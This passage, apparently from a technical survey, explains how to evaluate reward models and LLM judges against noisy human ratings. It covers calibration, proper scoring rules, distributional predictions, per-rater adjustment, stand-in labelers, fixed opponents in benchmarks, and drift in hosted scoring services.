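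An uninformative predictor can also have a low ECE. A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the answers appear in random order, people choose the first one half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone choose. If 80% of users are satisfied, a model that outputs 80% for every conversation is calibrated but does not distinguish good conversations from bad ones.

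### Brier score and log loss on noisy labels

Proper scoring rules penalise both bad calibration and lack of information. Let $m$ be the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A, and let $y$ be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average of $(m-y)^2$. Log loss, which Bradley-Terry models are trained to minimise, is the average negative log of the predicted probability of the chosen answer.

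To see what disagreement contributes, let $p$ be the share of the population that prefers A. The expected Brier score splits into model error and rater noise, just as squared error did in the derivation of PRMSE:

$$E[(m-y)^2] = (m-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The squared distance from the true share depends on the model, while $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single vote, which depends only on people. Log loss splits in the same way:

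$$E[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{m}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m}}_{\text{divergence}}\;\underbrace{-\,p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The divergence is zero if $m=p$ and positive otherwise. The entropy is the loss that remains even if the model predicts the true share. The table shows both scores when 70% of people prefer A.

| Predicted chance of A | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
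|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

If 70% of raters say yes, a prediction of 70% gets the best average score on both the Brier score and log loss, even though each rating is only a yes or a no. The Brier score penalises predictions of 50% and 90% equally because both are 20 points off, while log loss penalises the overconfident 90% more.

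A Brier score of 0.21 is perfect on pairs that split people 70 to 30 but poor on pairs that split them 90 to 10, where the lowest expected score is 0.09. Scores are therefore comparable only within a dataset, where the noise term is the same for every model and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The difference is an unbiased estimate of how much closer one model is to the true shares, in squared error, even with one rating per pair.

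Noise makes the difference in score between two predictions less precise. On pairs that split 70 to 30, about 80 ratings are enough for the difference in score between predictions of 70% and 90% to reach twice its standard error. Separating 70% from 75% takes about 1,300 ratings.

The noise term is also easy to estimate. Two randomly chosen people disagree about a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the lowest possible Brier score is half the disagreement rate. The agreement rate therefore determines the best possible Brier score exactly, although it gave only a range for the best possible accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on 27.4% of pairs, so the lowest expected score for their labels is 0.137.

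The model's own part of the score can be split again. Among pairs that get the same prediction $m$, with an average true share of $\bar p$,

$$\text{average of }(m-p)^2 = (m-\bar p)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

Reliability diagrams and ECE measure only the calibration error, $(m-\bar p)^2$. The variance term measures the loss from treating different pairs alike. Suppose half the pairs split 90 to 10 for the first answer, and half split 90 to 10 for the second. A model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error, but it loses 0.16 by failing to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Noise adds another 0.09, which brings the Brier score to 0.25.

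### Current reward models and judges

On two-way choices, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected Brier score of at most 0.25, which is the score for always predicting 50%. Some recent reward models score worse. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using data with several ratings per pair. They trained on either the share of raters who preferred each answer or only the majority's choice. The table shows the results on RewardBench and on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

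| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | Human-vote accuracy | Human-vote Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Three of the four models are overconfident on human votes. Their Brier scores are above 0.25, the score of a constant 50% prediction, even though all four models pick the preferred answer more than half the time. The two MultiPref models differ by 2.2 points in accuracy, but their Brier scores differ by 0.059, which is more than either could improve on a constant 50% prediction on these votes. On RewardBench, the majority-trained MultiPref model does better on both measures, presumably because most of those pairs have a clearly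 better answer, so confident predictions score well.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the change in raters. A model that learned from paid raters who had time to compare the answers could be well calibrated for them and still be overconfident when predicting the votes of casual visitors to a website.

LLM judges usually give a verdict instead of a score, so researchers need a way to get a probability from them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared several ways of doing this with training a judge to state an accurate probability. Their labels came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which judged each of 1,000 test pairs ten times while playing randomly chosen characters. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, include these:

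| How the judge gives a probability | Agreement with majority | Squared error against vote share | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States one when asked | 77.7% | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| States one after reasoning | 78.9% | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.145 |
| Share of 30 repeated verdicts | 79.2% | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| Model's internal probability of each verdict | 80.7% | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
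| The same after temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| States one after training with a Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 |

The last method uses reinforcement learning. The judge reads a pair, writes a probability $m$, and gets a reward of $1-(m-y)^2$, where $y$ is a single verdict. Because the Brier score is proper, the judge earns the highest average reward by stating the true share, even though it never sees it. Li and colleagues trained the judge on 50,000 pairs with one verdict each. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten verdicts each used the same number of verdicts and had a larger squared error, 0.097. The methods differ in other ways, but the result suggests that many pairs with one label each can be more useful than fewer pairs with precise labels.

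Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE on Gemma, although the paper reports that its trained judges beat the alternatives on every measure. The trained judge is still more useful because it matches the majority more often and is closer to the vote shares.

The published Brier scores probably use majority labels rather than the ten individual verdicts. With individual verdicts, subtracting each method's squared error against the vote share from its Brier score would leave the same amount of noise for every method. The remainder ranges from 0.018 for the trained judge to 0.039 for temperature scaling, a spread too large to be sampling error. If the ECEs also use majority labels, a judge can improve its ECE by being more confident than the votes justify.

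### Adjusting a model or retraining it

Developers with an overconfident model can adjust its probabilities or retrain it on the full distribution of ratings. Bisharat and colleagues compared the two methods on 9,553 Instagram comments that crowdworkers had identified as cyberbullying. Five people rated each comment, and the model had to predict what share of them would call it mild, moderate or severe. All five agreed on the severity of only 4.1% of the comments.

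The researchers started with a model trained on the most common rating for each comment. They applied temperature scaling, then a more flexible adjustment with 12 parameters, which they fitted first to the most common ratings and then to the full distributions of ratings. Finally, they retrained the model on the distributions and adjusted it again. The Brier score here sums the squared differences between the predicted probability of each of the three levels and that level's share of the five ratings.

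| Method | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Flexible adjustment, majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Flexible adjustment, full distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retraining plus flexible adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit | 0.069 | 100% |

The limit is above zero because five ratings are only a sample of what people think. In a simulation, even a model that predicted the true distribution exactly scored 0.069.

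Adjusting the existing model achieved nearly all of the gain and beat retraining without an adjustment, which scored 0.155. A measure of accuracy would not have shown the improvement, because macro-F1, the average F1 over the three levels, was 0.685 for the original model and 0.682 after the best adjustment.

The adjustment fitted to majority labels helped because the original model was so overconfident, but it didn't lower confidence enough. A model matches the majority more often than it matches a random rater, so confidence that fits the majority is too high for individuals. The adjustment fitted to distributions doesn't have this problem. It also didn't need five ratings per comment, scoring 0.146 when fitted to a single rating of each.

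The result held only partly on two other datasets. On a set of texts that raters labelled ironic or not, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement and retraining achieved 67%. On a set of abusive messages to chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%, and the flexible adjustment did worse than both, at 22%. Bisharat and colleagues write that temperature scaling recovers most of the possible improvement on all three datasets. That isn't true of the chatbot messages, although temperature scaling did achieve most of the improvement that retraining achieved there.

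Better calibration also didn't show which comments people would disagree about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.12 before the adjustment and 0.14 after. The models did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores above 0.3, because they rarely predicted that everyone would agree. A moderation team could use the adjusted probabilities to estimate how opinion divides across many comments, but not to find the contested ones.

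### Predicting the whole distribution of ratings

A single predicted score can't show whether raters agreed on a 3 or split between 1 and 5. A distributional predictor gives a probability for each rating. Researchers then need to measure the distance between the predicted and actual distributions.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. It ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone rates an answer 4, a prediction that everyone will rate it 3 gets the maximum distance of 2, and so does a prediction that everyone will rate it 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, also ignores order.

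The Wasserstein distance takes order into account. It is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 1 to $K$, it is

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_h(j)-F_m(j)\right|$$

where $F_h(j)$ is the share of human ratings at or below $j$, and $F_m(j)$ is the model's prediction of that share. In the example, it is 1 for the prediction of 3 and 3 for the prediction of 1.

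These distances work well if each item has many ratings. With one rating per item, the Wasserstein distance is lowest on average if the model puts all its probability on the median, even when people disagree. The ranked probability score avoids this by squaring the differences:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(F_m(j)-\mathbf{1}[y\le j]\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score for the question "is the rating $j$ or lower?", summed over every $j$ below the top of the scale. It is therefore proper, and its noise cancels in comparisons between models.

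Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models could not identify the pairs on which raters preferred opposite answers. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a Skywork reward model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 76%, not far below the 84% it gave when raters agreed on a winner. LLM judges named a winner about as often when raters strongly disagreed (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

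A model can be calibrated and still give the same probability to pairs on which raters agree and pairs on which they split. If 80% of the population prefers A on every pair, four raters will all choose A on 41% of pairs and disagree on most of the rest, purely by chance. The correct prediction is 80% for every pair. Calibration has to be checked by grouping pairs by predicted probability, because grouping them by the raters' votes can make a perfect model look unable to distinguish clear preferences from divided ones.

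The Skywork result on ties is harder to excuse. A single score per answer also can't show whether a small gap means that nobody cares which answer wins or that people care and are evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of distributional model on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. One predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. A reward difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 counts as a strong preference. The other predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. The AUC below is the chance that the model ranks a strongly divided pair as more divisive than another pair, so guessing gets 0.5.

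| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The distributional models detect disagreement better than chance, with little or no loss of accuracy. But an AUC of 0.65 is modest, and anyone using these models to screen for divisive pairs would also flag many ordinary ones.

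The variances also need care, because pairwise choices don't determine their scale. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by adding rough labels for whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. When a language model supplied these labels, the Brier score on human votes fell from 0.264 to 0.246 for models trained on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.242 to 0.239 for those trained on MultiPref.

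A mean and a variance can't represent two opposing groups of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible method. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and a small network turns random noise into a reward in ten steps. Repeating this with fresh noise gives 32 rewards that together approximate the distribution of human ratings. The researchers compared these rewards with the several ratings that each HelpSteer2 answer received. Their baseline predicted the same distribution for every answer, that of all the ratings in the dataset.

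| Rating | Method | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model is better on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, the baseline that ignores the answer is better on two of the three. The diffusion model is better only on Wasserstein distance, which suggests that it places ratings in roughly the right part of the scale but gets the exact share of each rating wrong.

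These distances are hard to judge without an estimate of the noise. HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per answer. If the true probabilities of the five scores were 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, a model that predicted exactly these probabilities would still have an average L1 distance of 0.88 from three ratings and 0.65 from five. The diffusion model's 0.907 could be close to the best possible or far from it.

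Wang and colleagues also found that the model's rewards fell into separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. The model can partly distinguish the answers that divide people, but it often predicts a division where the raters largely agree.

### When pooled calibration hides individual raters

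Even a correct distribution doesn't show why people disagree. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Van Gogh painting that makes half its viewers feel content and half feel sad. The viewers could be two groups that see the painting differently, or every viewer could be torn between the two feelings. A prediction of 50% is calibrated either way, and a proper scoring rule applied to single choices can't distinguish the two cases.

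The difference matters for predicting a particular person's response. Suppose viewers fall into two equal groups that usually give opposite answers, and members of each give their group's usual answer 90% of the time. Knowing a viewer's group would lower the expected log loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If instead every viewer is equally likely to give either answer, knowing who the viewer is would not lower the loss. Asking people twice would help distinguish the two cases, because viewers would repeat their answer 82% of the time in the first and only 50% in the second.

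Li and colleagues train a language model to list the beliefs that people might hold about an item, how common each belief is, and how people who hold it would answer. They use information about the raters, such as demographic group, only during training. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the average divergence between the model's predictions and each group's actual answers was 0.035, compared with 0.055 for the best alternative built on the same small model. The lists of beliefs are less certain than the predictions, because different lists can fit the same answers equally well.

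Pooling also hides differences in how raters use a scale. Suppose one rater scores every answer 10 points above the model's prediction and another scores every answer 10 points below it. The average error is zero at every level of the scale, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong by 10 points for each rater.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects this by giving each rater a slope and an offset:

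$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j \times \text{model's score} + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

Rater $j$'s slope, $\alpha_j$, is the number of rating points the rater adds for each extra point of the model's score. The offset, $\beta_j$, measures how strict or generous the rater is in general. Most people rate too few answers for estimates of either to be reliable, so each estimate is adjusted part of the way towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. If the two variances are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average.

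Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM users who rated chatbot answers out of 100. With one slope and offset for everyone, the model's RMSE on held-out ratings was 25.5 points. Estimating a separate slope and offset for each user lowered it to 23.7, and moving those estimates towards the average lowered it to 23.3, a reduction of 8.6% overall. On the PluriHarms ratings, the reduction was 9.7%.

Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offsets. Some of it appeared even when Raj shuffled the model's scores, since generous raters give high scores to almost any answer. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3% because a positive slope and an offset can't change the ranking of a rater's answers.

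Demographic information was a poor substitute for a user's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically clear effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

Even after calibration, a model can remain less accurate for one group than for another. In the irony dataset used by Bisharat and colleagues, the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of texts. Adjusting a model trained on majority labels improved its Brier score from 0.283 to 0.212 for men's ratings and from 0.318 to 0.249 for women's. Retraining it on the full distributions improved both slightly more, to 0.205 and 0.244, but left the gap between the groups almost unchanged. A model that produces one distribution per text can't match both groups when they rate that text differently.

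## Fixed models as benchmarks

An RMSE of 0.86 stars is hard to judge alone, because the lowest possible error depends on the items and the raters. Researchers can compare it with the error of a fixed model on the same ratings, which serves as a baseline for new models to beat. They can also use a fixed model to rate items in place of people, or to provide answers that are compared head-to-head with those of every chatbot they test.

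### Baselines

The simplest baseline predicts the mean rating for every item, and R-squared already compares a predictor with it. A stronger baseline uses one obvious feature, such as the length of an answer. On the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, always picking the longer answer was 59.8% accurate. The best reward model was 66.6% accurate, about 17 points better than guessing but only about 7 points better than the length baseline.

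For ratings on a scale, the usual comparison is the share of the baseline's squared error that the new predictor removes:

$$\text{improvement} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Rater noise adds the same amount to both errors, so the improvement looks smaller when the ratings are noisier.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 users had given to 18,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions had an RMSE at least 10% lower than that of Cinematch, its own recommender system. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) describes the contest and its results.

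Netflix withheld another 2.8 million ratings and split them randomly into a quiz set and a test set. Whenever a team submitted predictions, a public leaderboard showed their RMSE on the quiz set. The prize depended on RMSE on the test set, so teams gained nothing by tuning their systems to the leaderboard.

| Predictor | RMSE on quiz set | RMSE on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | not given |
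| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Prize target | none | 0.8572 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

Cutting RMSE by 10% cuts squared error by 19%, because $0.90^2 = 0.81$. Cinematch had an RMSE about 10% lower than the film averages, so Netflix was asking for roughly the same proportional gain again. If rater noise contributed 0.30 to the squared error, as in the earlier example of the magic barrier, the winners removed about 29% of the avoidable error.

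Two of Netflix's choices made Cinematch a fair baseline. For the contest, Netflix trained Cinematch without the other customer information it normally used, and scored it on ratings it hadn't seen. Scoring even a very simple baseline on its own training data can make it look too good. For example, the film averages had an RMSE of 1.0104 on the ratings used to compute them, but 1.0540 on the quiz set.

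On 26 July 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted the winning predictions. Twenty minutes later, The Ensemble, a merger of many teams, submitted predictions with the same RMSE to four decimal places. Under the rules, further digits didn't count, so the prize went to the earlier submission.

The Netflix Prize leaderboard led to little overfitting to the quiz set. The winners' RMSE was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set. Cinematch's was also 0.0011 higher, and nobody had tuned Cinematch to the leaderboard, so the test set must have been slightly harder.

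### Standard models of speech and video quality

Telephone engineers can't assemble a panel of listeners every time they adjust a network, so they use models that predict how listeners would rate the speech. One such model, PESQ, was adopted as a standard by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2001. It compares the speech that reaches the listener with the original recording and estimates the average rating people would give. Anyone with a newer model can run PESQ on the same recordings and report which model's estimates are closer to the listeners' ratings.

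Standards bodies test such models before adopting them. In one round of tests by the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), panels of viewers rated television clips and the competing models scored the same clips. The group used clips that varied widely in quality to bring out differences between the models, but a wide range also raises every model's correlation with the viewers' ratings.

ITU's *P.1401* (2020) sets out a common procedure for evaluating models that predict ratings of voice, audio or video. Besides RMSE and Pearson's correlation, it includes tests of whether the difference between two models is statistically significant. It also includes a version of RMSE that allows for uncertainty in the ratings by ignoring the part of each error that lies within the confidence interval of the item's mean rating. If the mean is 3.4 with a confidence interval of ±0.3, a prediction of 3.9 counts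 as an error of 0.2 and a prediction of 3.6 counts as no error.

This allowance makes a model look more accurate when the ratings are noisier. Suppose a model's predictions are always half a point too high. Its adjusted RMSE would be about 0.32 if the mean ratings had a standard error of 0.1, and 0.18 if the standard error were 0.25. PRMSE doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the average noise variance instead of making an allowance for each error separately.

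A model adopted as a standard is still inexact. In a recommendation on video quality, ITU (2004) notes that its users need to estimate its resolving power, which is how far apart two of the model's scores must be before viewers would reliably see a difference. Engineers need this figure because they use the model's scores in place of viewers' ratings.

### Reward models as stand-ins for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave reward models the same role in AI research. Their experiments needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they defined the scores of one reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, as the truth. They called it the "gold" reward model.

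The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could measure exactly how far each smaller model's scores differed from the gold model's, even after using the smaller model to improve a chatbot. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this experiment the closest to its own.

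Unlike human labels, the gold model's labels have no noise. If it scored answer A 0.5 above answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that 62% of people prefer A, but the label always favoured A. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing labels at random from these probabilities, but switched to always favouring the higher-scored answer because the random labels gave noisier results.

A perfect predictor can score 100% on labels with the noise removed, but at most 73% to 84% on labels from people like InstructGPT's labelers. Models trained on noise-free labels become overconfident because the labels contain no split votes, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the smaller models' scores after training to fit the gold model's probabilities. Their reward models did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even though the labels were perfectly consistent, so reward models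 trained on human labels would probably need more.

A stand-in for human raters can produce split votes, as the characters in Li and colleagues' study did, but the characters may not disagree about the same things as real people. The best trained judge matched the characters' majority vote on 87.1% of pairs. On PandaLM, a separate dataset with human labels, a trained Gemma judge agreed with people 73.2% of the time. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the use of a stand-in raised the judge's measured accuracy.

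### Circular agreement

A stand-in can also favour models that share its errors. Suppose its scores are people's true scores plus a bias towards long answers, and that this bias has half the variance of the true scores. Model A was trained on the same data and gives identical scores. Model B doesn't have this bias but makes random errors with a quarter of the variance of the true scores.

| | Correlation with the stand-in | Correlation with people's true scores |
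|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Anyone who relied only on labels from the model standing in for human raters would choose the wrong model, and collecting more of those labels wouldn't help. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not hold for real people.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) reversed the comparison by using models to check human labels. They counted how many of eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench agreed with each human label in HH-RLHF, the dataset Wu used in his experiments on swapped labels.

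| Models that agree with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On over 25% of pairs, fewer than half of the models agreed with the human label, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that the labels are highly unreliable. But each label is one person's choice. If these raters agreed with each other about as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, even a perfect predictor of majority opinion would contradict between 16% and 27% of the labels. Ordinary disagreement between raters could therefore account for most or all of the 25%.

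All eight models contradict the label on 7.1% of pairs. If each model were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than 0.01% of pairs. Either many of those labels are mistakes or the models share the same errors, and the count alone doesn't show which.

To find out, the researchers asked three new annotators to judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups. The annotators agreed with the original label more often in groups where more models had agreed with it, which is evidence in the models' favour. In the group where no model agreed with the label, most annotators also rejected it for some pairs, and the researchers attributed 64% of those pairs to plain labelling errors. That percentage is based on at most 40 pairs and on the researchers' own judgement of the causes.

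Annotators often said that both answers in a harmlessness pair were bad. A reward model cannot indicate this, so much of its disagreement with the harmlessness labels may be on pairs where the annotators had no real preference.

The final test was more circular. Yeh and colleagues trained a chatbot on the cleaned dataset, and GPT-4 judged that it won or tied 77% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on the original data. Developers often train reward models of this kind on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4. If the cleaning made the labels agree more with the eight models, GPT-4 might rate the new chatbot higher whether or not people did.

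### Synthetic labels in robot training

In robotics, a stand-in can be a formula instead of a trained model. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Researchers in this field usually label pairs of video clips automatically, by calculating which clip scores higher under a hand-written reward formula. Metcalf and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge each pair and used the most common answer as the human label.

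In the first round, the human and synthetic labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. People often called a pair a tie, but the formula never produced one, so every human tie counted as a mismatch. The match rates therefore understate how often the labels agreed when people had a preference.

The model in the figure learned better from human labels at first and from synthetic labels later. The table shows its performance after the last round of labels, as a share of its performance when trained directly on the formula.

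| Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that people give less useful guidance once the clips look close to the goal. Another explanation is that the measure is biased towards the synthetic labels, because the same formula produced those labels and scored the final performance. The figure that learned to "walk" from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground. It may have learned what people liked and received a lower score as a result. Metcalf and colleagues consider synthetic labels good enough for developing and comparing training methods, but the result for standing suggests that people still need to check a method's final performance.

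### Fixed opponents

Chatbot benchmarks often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed opponent's. The opponent can be a set of human-written texts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the paper's models to human-written ones. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks, use another chatbot's answers. Testing every model against one opponent takes far fewer comparisons than testing every pair of models.

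Readers can interpret a win rate only if they know the opponent. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula holds and model Y scores 0.3 higher than model X. The table shows their win rates over 750 prompts against opponents of different strengths. The last column shows the difference between the two win rates divided by its standard error, treating the win rates as independent.

| Opponent | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
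|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as X | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 below X | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 below X | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Y is better than X by the same amount in every row, but their win rates are close against a weak opponent because both nearly always win. Their win rates are also close against a very strong opponent because both nearly always lose. A benchmark with a fixed opponent therefore becomes less useful for distinguishing models as newer models overtake that opponent.

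Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 chatbots as the fixed opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairings and with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. These are some of the Kendall correlations when DeepSeek-v3 was the judge:

| Opponent | With the ranking from all pairings | With the human ranking |
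|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 models and the worst choice of fixed opponent. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. With o3 as the opponent, about 21 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order than when every model was compared with every other. With the mid-ranking Gemma, the number was 5. Even with the best opponent, the ranking correlated only moderately with the human one, so choosing a better opponent doesn't fix a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

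A prompt helps to separate two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the opponent. This happened for 45% of comparisons with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest rate. If the better model does better on 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the opponent, that requires about 1,370 prompts in total, but the benchmark has 750.

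Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest a test that also counts how strongly the judge preferred each answer. In their simulation, it lowered the number of prompts needed for an average opponent from 1,143 to 930, still more than the benchmark has. They recommend choosing a middling opponent, but avoiding fixed opponents when comparing three or fewer models.

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that models fall on a single scale, but a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. In the four sets of three models tested, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when the three models were similar in quality.

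Over whole sets of prompts, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycles among 20 models, but how far one model led another still depended on the opponent. Having every model play every other raised the Kendall correlation with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which means 4 more of the 190 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. They also propose choosing each new model's opponents based on its results so far, so that a new model in a ranking of 20 needs about 5 opponents instead of 19.

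### When a fixed model changes

Scores from different months are comparable only if everything that affects them stays the same. For an LLM judge, this includes the test items, the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the order of the answers and the rule that turns the judge's text into a verdict. Researchers can control most of this when they run the model themselves, but a company that hosts a model can change it without telling anyone.

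*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) documents a change in the scores from Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. In 2020, researchers used it to score RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings for testing language models, and it rated 21,744 of them as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023, it rated only 11,676 as toxic. The paper describes this as a 49% fall, though the counts give 46%.

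Researchers often copy older methods' toxicity scores from earlier papers and score only their own method. If the scoring service has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method looks less toxic than the old ones even if its output is no better. For example, the detoxification method UDDIA had a published score of 33.2%, where lower is better, but the same text scored 23.6% a few months later.

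HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time, had the same problem after about six months. Rescoring the saved output changed the toxicity results of 13 of its 37 models. Because a model that moves in the ranking displaces others, 24 models changed rank, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' output, record the scoring date and rescore old output before comparing it with new output. They suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, every earlier model needs rescoring.

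The harm from retiring a model depends on how researchers were using it. They can keep using a retired opponent if they saved its answers, and a retired baseline if they saved its predictions for the test items. Saved output can't replace a judge or a stand-in, because both have to score new answers. If one is retired, researchers have to choose a replacement and use it to rescore every earlier model's answers. They can avoid this by starting with a model whose weights they can download and keep.

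### The bootstrap

Even with everything fixed, a different sample of items or raters would give a slightly different score. The bootstrap estimates the size of this variation. From a test set of 1,000 items, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all, and computes the score on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The method works for statistics such as QWK that have no simple formula for their sampling error.

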